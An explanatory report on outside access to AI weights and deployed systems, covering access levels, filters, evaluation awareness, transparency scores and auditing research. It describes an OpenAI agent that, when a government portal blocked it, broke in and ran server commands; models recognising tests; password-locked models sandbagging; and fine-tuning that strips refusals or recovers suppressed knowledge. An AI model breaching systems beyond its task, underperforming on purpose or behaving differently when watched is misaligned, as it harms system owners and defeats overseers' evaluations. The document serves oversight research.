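# Government access to AI model weights and outside visibility into deployed AI systems

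## Model weights, deployed systems and levels of access

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and anyone with a copy of both can run, study and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only the use of the models. Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. When the weights are private, governments, auditors and researchers depend on the developer for most of what they know about the model.

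Someone who examines a copy of a model's weights can learn a great deal about what the model can do, but much less about what the deployed system does for the people who use it. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, memory and monitoring, and a copy of the weights doesn't include the customers' instructions, the filters or the conversations.

### From input to output

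Today's leading models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. Each of those strengths is a weight. A single neuron does very little:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are numbers from the previous layer, the w's are the weights, b is another learned number, and f is a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. With that function, inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and b at zero, the activation is 0.7. If the second weight were −1.2, the sum would be −0.2 and the activation would be zero.

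A language model applies the same kind of arithmetic to text, but in a far more complex arrangement. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

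A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its activations exist only while a request is running and are lost unless the developer saves them. A government with a copy of the weights can therefore produce activations for any prompt it enters, but it does not have the activations from users' real conversations.

Training sets the weights. The developer's software runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output (the loss, L) and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, puts the number of examples in the first stage of training in the billions or trillions, and the cost of developing a leading system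 from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights avoids most of that cost, which is one reason developers guard them.

An examiner can also use gradients, keeping the weights fixed, to look for the change to the prompt that would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. It produces a new set of weights. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

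### One request, step by step

People rarely use an AI model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent has even more parts, because it uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps.

In a hypothetical case, a software firm rents a model from its developer and uses it to build a maintenance agent for clients. An employee of one client types, "Our login page crashes on long passwords. Find the bug, and show me whether an attacker could use it to take over the server."

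The firm's software places the firm's system instructions in front of the employee's message. The employee never sees these instructions, which cover what the agent is for, which tools it has and what it must not touch. The instructions and the message go to the developer's servers together.

The next safeguard is the input filter, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as having two stages in Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the company's latest model sold to the general public. A probe, which is a small detector running on the model's activations, screens all traffic and sends whatever looks related to hacking to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. The word "input" is slightly imprecise, since activations arise only once the model has begun to process the request.

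If the request gets through, the model generates text. Some of it may be a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Some of it consists of tool calls, which are short commands in a fixed format. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, carries out each command, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the result back to the model. This loop might run dozens of times for the login bug. An output filter then checks the draft answer, the employee receives the final text, and the developer's servers log the exchange.

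| Step | User | Business customer | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | No | Yes, as their writer | Yes | No |
| Input filter | At most a notice that it fired | At most a notice that it fired | Yes, with scores and thresholds | Only in tests the developer agrees to |
| Model | The answer, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | The same, and the tool calls | All text, and activations if it saves them | Answers to its own test prompts, if it has access; internals only with deeper access |
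| Tool calls | What the product displays | The calls and their effects on its machines | The calls and the results that come back | No |
| Output filter | The final text | The final text | The draft, the filter's result and the final text | Only in tests the developer agrees to |
| Log | Own chat history | Own records | All traffic it retains | Only if the developer hands it over or a law compels it |

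The developer sees the most, but not everything. If the agent deletes a file on the firm's server, the developer has the command and whatever message came back, but cannot inspect the server to see the damage. A company's staff also don't look at all the data they could. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026, it began to require that all traffic on models of that class be retained for 30 days, and said it would log every instance of human access to the data.

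The government column is nearly empty, and the user and customer columns are also empty for systems that developers run only inside the company. Outsiders cannot even get replies from these systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies them as the systems the public and policymakers know least about.

### Two products from one set of weights

Anthropic sells its latest model in two forms, which it says have identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted organisations and has some of the filters for biology and hacking relaxed.

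The login request asks for proof that an attack works, which is the kind of request Fable's filter is designed to catch. Most interfaces send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the employee using Fable would get Opus's answer. A vetted security team sending the same request to Mythos, with the hacking filters off, would get an answer from the new model.

Safeguards make a large difference. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, from 50 categories, into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so this is not a success rate for attacks on an ordinary user's browser. Anthropic reports no hacking scores for Fable 5.1. The model's filters fired consistently across these tests, and the company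 concluded that Fable performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such tasks.

An examiner who tested only Mythos would be right about the weights but wrong about what the public can get from Fable, while testing only Fable would give the wrong picture of the weights. The two products hardly differ outside the filtered subjects. Anthropic said of the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus, and that performance in those sessions was effectively the same as that of Mythos. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

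System prompts, like filters, can cause such differences. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But system prompts can also make a model's behavior worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than its recent predecessors to follow system prompts that ask for false statements, at least where the harm seems low. Business customers write their own system prompts, and studying the weights would not reveal what those prompts contain.

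Some safeguards are trained into the weights. A model with refusal training may decline a request even when every external filter is off, so turning off the filters does not necessarily reveal everything the model can do. Anthropic therefore also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it engages outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Reports of test results need to specify which version was tested. The card describes Mythos 5.1 somewhat inconsistently, in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having certain safeguards relaxed.

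### Five kinds of access

The usual terms for an examiner's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added two new terms, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

Black-box access means an examiner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the system's internals. The examiner can learn whether a given prompt produces a harmful answer, but not whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

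Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. If a model refuses the login request, the refusal reads the same whether its opening words had a probability of 55% or 99.9%. Only the probabilities show how close the model came to complying.

White-box access gives an examiner full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities, such as attack-writing skills that refusal training had hidden.

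De facto white-box access lets an examiner run any analysis on a model's internals through a controlled interface, but not copy the weights. The examiner can, for example, use gradients to search for a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. A government asking for weights could therefore, in principle, learn most of what it would learn from a copy without having one.

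Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made the model and how people use it, including training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. It can reveal that the questions in a public test were already in the training data, which would make a high score worthless. It ranges from a short public summary to full records of training and testing. It is independent of white-box access, since someone can have all the weights without the documents, or the documents without any access to the model.

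Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum because an output clearly comes from the system being audited, whereas the effect of code or training data is open to argument. They also think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because there are far too many possible inputs to test and the choice of prompts affects the result. The two positions partly overlap, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions and whether it follows good practice, and recommend adding grey-box information where a case calls for it.

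Neither black-box nor white-box access shows how other people use a deployed system. An examiner who types prompts into the public product sees its real filters, but only the replies to those prompts. Logs and other deployment records, which fall under outside-the-box access, cover what millions of other people ask and what their agents then do.

### The bodies involved

The US government tests models through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and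 unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. The centre can examine some models without an agreement because their weights are public. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the centre has since assessed the model.

The centre's position is unsettled. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year,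 about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tests both models and their safeguards. Anthropic said that in a brief trial of Fable 5's filters, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of them. The European AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. METR, a non-profit evaluator best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, was one of the outside testers of Mythos 5.1.

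## Why outsiders want to see how systems behave in use

The main argument for watching systems in use is that a popular system answers far more prompts than any examiner could write, and those prompts come from people the examiner has never met.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose a system does something harmful with probability p each time someone uses it, and suppose that tests resemble real use. The chance that n independent tests turn up the behaviour at least once is:

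1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single test passes without incident, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n tests do.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a particular behaviour in each test or use. An evaluator who ran 100,000 tests would have about a 9.5% chance of finding it, and would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance. If people used the system a billion times a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

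By the same formula, an evaluator who runs 100,000 tests and finds no sign of trouble can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 cases daily.

Good evaluators do better than this because they test where they expect trouble instead of picking prompts at random, but they have to know where to look. Suppose the harmful behaviour occurs only in one business customer's agent, which accounts for one use in 1,000, and appears in one of every 1,000 uses of that agent. The overall rate is again one in a million. An evaluator who knows about the agent needs only about 3,000 tests of it for a 95% chance of finding the problem. An evaluator who doesn't know about it, and never tries its combination of instructions and tools, won't find the problem with any number of tests.

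### Why tests may not resemble use

The calculation assumed that tests resemble use. One reason to doubt this is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

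The researchers measured each model's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

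Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That reasoning assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real-use transcripts came from public sources and may differ from any company's actual traffic. Writing style also confounds the measurement. Which model had produced a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every model that judged the transcripts rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues also found that models beat chance, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best scored below a simple human baseline.

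Being able to recognise a test, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are different things. There is some evidence that models think about being tested without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Such remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the activations of six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

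A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. The model may behave well because it detects signs of being watched, or badly because it treats the scenario as a simulation without consequences. In a test of ability, it might underperform on purpose. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness simply by assuming that behaviour in real use is a little worse.

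A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always spoil the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A model asked to do something unusual and high-stakes might reasonably wonder whether the request is real, but it would wonder the same thing if a real user asked, so the test still represents use. The problem arises when a fake file system or an implausible email reveals the test. To tell the two kinds of suspicion apart, the UK AISI researchers needed transcripts of models working on real tasks. Outsiders also need records of real use to check whether tests resemble it.

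Deployed systems also change after testing. The software firm in the earlier example might connect its maintenance agent to a client's payroll system a month after launch, or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the developer's tests would cover neither change. The client's accountant might start using the agent to prepare tax filings, which nobody planned for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem is inherent in agents. People buy agents because they work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single replies, and most businesses that deploy agents can't afford to do it thoroughly.

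### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent on an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal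 program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and ministers described the impact as low.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after a search of past runs | OpenAI |
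| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 19 September | A minister's office passes on the news | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
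| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI could have found the breach in June because it had the records of the agent's run, but nobody had noticed it. The company began searching its old runs only after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. After finding the breach, it waited about four weeks to tell Australia, a delay it put down to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

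Services Australia could also have noticed the breach, since the agent was running commands on its server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. The server's logs might have shown the strange commands, but probably not that they came from an AI agent looking up spending figures for a test.

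Everyone else depended on OpenAI's email. A copy of the model's weights would have helped Australia's AI Safety Institute find out whether the model could exploit such a weakness, and perhaps whether it was inclined to, but not what an agent did on a given day in June, because weights don't contain a record of that.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he promised the company would notify affected parties immediately in future, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

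In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other websites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

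This is a single case, and it fits the argument imperfectly because the agent broke into the portal during a test on the live internet, not while serving customers. Visibility that covered only released products would have missed it, so the case also supports outside access to records of developers' internal runs.

### What developers publish by default

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. The Anthropic card discussed earlier is a detailed example. Because system cards appear at release, they mostly cover what developers learned before the public began using the model.

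The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest attempt to measure what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies answered the questions in their own transparency reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, and all 13 companies had a chance to dispute their scores.

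The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, both of which sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The index measures only disclosure, so a company's score does not show how good or safe its models are.

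Companies publish their rules for users much more readily than facts about what users do. All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, but on average they earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for the model's impact. They averaged 43% for monitoring after release, which includes procedures for reporting misuse and security incidents. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with leading on usage data because it has published findings from a million consumer conversations.

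A company can score highly on usage even if it lacks some of the information itself. Wan and colleagues give a company the point if it says that it lacks some information and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer, which did best in this area, disclosed that they lack information from their business customers about how much those customers use the models and for what. In such cases, the developer's logs would not be enough to show how its models are used.

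Disclosure about testing was also uneven. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

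The average fell from 58 in 2024, but that overstates the decline in transparency because the researchers made the questions harder, and 55 of the 100 were new. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) advises caution in reading the fall for this reason. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses the computing power and energy it used in training. Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of contacted companies submitted reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and later system cards may contain more.

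### Objections to giving outsiders more

Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, their employers and their marriages, and most never expected a government official to read those conversations. A state with unrestricted access to the logs would have a powerful means of surveillance. This is a strong argument against handing over raw conversations in bulk, but a much weaker one against sharing totals, such as how often a filter fired or how many agents had access to a command line. Researchers have methods for studying usage without exposing individuals, though totals can still identify people when the groups are small. Privacy was hardly at issue in the Medicare case, because the agent was working on OpenAI's own test question and no customer was involved.

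Trade secrets are another common reason for refusing. In the first index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) noted that companies often call such information proprietary, or say that sharing it would weaken their market position and endanger society. They replied that these claims don't negate the risks of the technology, which the same companies openly acknowledge, or the value of greater transparency. They also thought that companies could easily disclose more, because for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company already disclosed enough, although no company scored above 54. IBM later scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index asks for. But IBM may have had less to protect, since it estimated the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions. Copyright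 lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about training data.

These reasons apply mostly to how companies build models. Customer lists and usage figures also have commercial value, but a company can give them to a regulator in confidence.

The security objection is partly right, because a full description of a filter would help people get around it, and a report of an unrepaired weakness would help people exploit it. A general description carries less risk. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft, though these two cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Delaying public disclosure also reduces the risk. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline nine days before Albanese told the public about it. OpenAI could have told the agency in August without telling anyone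 else.

The worry that outsiders would have too much material to read is harder to answer. OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach, with its own models doing much of the reading on about 7,000 specialised chips. The work costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the annual budget of the US government's testing centre would last less than three weeks. Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent produces long, dense records faster than people can read them, and that people who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention. Short messages can also be missed, as when an email at Services Australia went unread for a day and a half.

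Outsiders can ask for less, such as summaries, reports of serious incidents and the right to inspect particular records. But then they depend on the developer, and on the developer's models, to pick out what matters. Spot checks of the raw records would reduce that dependence but not eliminate it.

Some critics would rather rely on testing before release than on outside monitoring of use, with lawsuits to deal with harms that testing misses. Testing can prevent harm that records of use often reveal only after it has happened, which is a reason to do both. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, proposes a network of independent laboratories at universities and non-profits, funded by governments and philanthropists, that would test systems before and after deployment and publish the results. Hatheway answers the complaint that outside scrutiny stifles innovation by arguing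 that people adopt technology they trust, and cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey is weak support, because it doesn't show that independent testing would make those people less wary.

Liability gives a company that expects to pay for damage a reason to watch its own systems, without any official having to read its logs. But injured parties can sue only if they know that something happened and who caused it. In the Medicare case, the victim learned both from the company that caused the breach. The threat of lawsuits can also make companies disclose less, and Wan and colleagues suggest it as one reason developers publish less about risks than about abilities. Liability also does little about incidents that cause no measurable loss. The Medicare breach exposed aggregate statistics and some file names, which would hardly support a large claim for damages,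 although the same method might have done far more harm on a server that held patient records.

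## What each level of access lets an examiner find

What an examiner finds when testing a model before release depends partly on the access the developer gives. An examiner who can only prompt the model sees only the behaviour those prompts elicit. Access to the model's internal activations, or permission to retrain it, gives the examiner more ways to look for problems, but in experiments comparing levels of access, the deepest level has not always produced the best results.

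### From prompts to activations

An examiner with black-box access writes prompts, collects the answers and scores them. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, its training may have taught it to refuse, a filter may have blocked the prompt or the answer, or the examiner may have prompted it badly. If the developer supplies a reduced-safeguard model, with the filters off and no refusal training, and the score stays low, the cause is probably a lack of ability or poor prompting. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still count testing such a model as black-box access, because the examiner sees only outputs. They add that an examiner who has only the commercial product may reach its request limits before collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

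The model's written reasoning also helps an examiner tell these cases apart. It may show that the model worked out the right answer and then withheld it, which the final reply would not show. Products often display only a summary of the reasoning, so the developer has to supply the full text. But the model generates that text too, and it can act on something without writing it down.

Output probabilities, a form of grey-box access, make measurement more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability p = 0.3. One reply tells the examiner only whether the model was right that time. After N replies, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.046 for 100 replies. If the model answers without reasoning first, an interface that returns probabilities gives the 0.3 in a single run. For a longer answer y to a prompt x, the examiner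 multiplies the probabilities of the tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An examiner who can see the probability of each token can multiply them to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, even one it would give only once in 100,000 tries. Without the probabilities, the examiner would need about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing that answer. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can take countless forms. The same probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's internal dimensions, which developers prefer to keep secret.

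Fine-tuning lets an examiner test whether an ability is dormant. The examiner supplies a handful of examples, the developer's servers adjust the weights, and the examiner repeats the test. So few examples can't teach a difficult subject, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. Researchers classify this technique differently. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on the examiner's own data under grey-box access, and reserve white-box access for examiners who can also change the loss function. Casper and colleagues place all fine-tuning above grey-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether an evaluator could retrain the model.

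Using gradients to search for revealing prompts is much more efficient than trial and error. The examiner's software tries the changes to the prompt that the gradient favours, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The result is an ordinary prompt that any user could type, so the examiner needs gradients only to find it. Another technique alters the model's activations directly while it runs. No user of a closed product could do that, but it tests the model more severely than prompts can.

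Probes are usually very simple. A linear probe takes the list of activations a at one point in the model and computes

s = w · a + b

where w and b are numbers that the examiner has fitted to examples. For a study of deception, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, instructed models to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed the instruction with a true or false statement, and fitted probes to tell the two conditions apart. They then applied the probes to the models' test answers. A high score means that the activations resemble those of a model told to be dishonest, which is weaker evidence than catching the model in a lie.

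### Three dimensions and three access levels

An evaluator may learn less from a week of full access to a model than from a month of partial access. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe an evaluator's position by its access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

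| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, versions from earlier in training, written reasoning, and the option to switch filters off | Adds output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to the filters |
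| Information | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | Adds details of tool connections, settings used when the model runs, and internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, the design of the agent software, full internal test reports, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
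| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

In practice, evaluators have had less time than AL1 provides. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had at most about a quarter of that time to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Charnock and colleagues give the period as a week in one place and less than a week in another. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or repeat failed runs.

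AL1 and AL2 are less distinct than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design or repeat tests, but they assign it the same 20 days as AL2, so the two levels differ only in access and information.

The dimensions also generally don't substitute for one another. Complete documentation of the training data is unlikely to expose a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a hidden trigger is in the prompt), and an evaluator with only a few days can't read all of it anyway. Output probabilities, however, partly make up for a shortage of time, because the evaluator needs fewer replies for the same precision.

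Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, with the security measures that other industries use for inspections. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements. Most evidence on the value of deeper access comes from models with public weights.

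### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that use prompts with attacks that change the model itself. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved versions at several stages of training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 techniques. Five searched for prompts, two of them using gradients, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

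The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 0.25. The table gives the share of correct answers for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
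| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting had mostly hidden the knowledge, but an examiner limited to prompts would have concluded that it had been removed. Most of the recovery came from fine-tuning, which took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step brought back more than 25 percentage points. The "tamper attack resistance" models resisted recovery best, but their training had damaged them so badly that they often had trouble writing fluently.

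Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could warn of prompts that nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. UK AISI staff then ran a private prompt attack that the models' defenders had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If a model stays harmless after fine-tuning, an unknown prompt is unlikely to make it dangerous. Che and colleagues compare this approach to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

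Fine-tuning results could greatly overstate what a user can get from a closed model. With the language-memory method, fine-tuning brought the score to 0.71, while the best prompt reached only 0.38. For a model whose weights are public or stolen, 0.71 is the relevant figure, because anyone with the weights can do the fine-tuning. All 65 models also descend from one small model, so the 64-in-65 figure may not hold for larger ones. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a toolkit of the same name that gives researchers a common way to run such attacks and measure how much general ability a model keeps afterward.

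### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

In Che and colleagues' experiment, the examiners knew what the model was supposed to have forgotten. Examiners of a new model don't know its true ability, and a model could mislead them by deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, staged a game to see whether examiners could detect sandbagging.

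A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they scored below their true ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, although two of those had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The percentages show how strongly the blue team believed that each model was sandbagging.

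| Model | What the red team had made | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks; also overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

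The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. It may have overstated its confidence, since winning required it to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% for each innocent model. Even so, after the first phase it said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Cedar fooled the team because the red team had trained it, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one, including the probabilities the smaller model assigned to tokens. Cedar therefore made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list of objects, Cedar answered 8 and the small model answered 6. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11.

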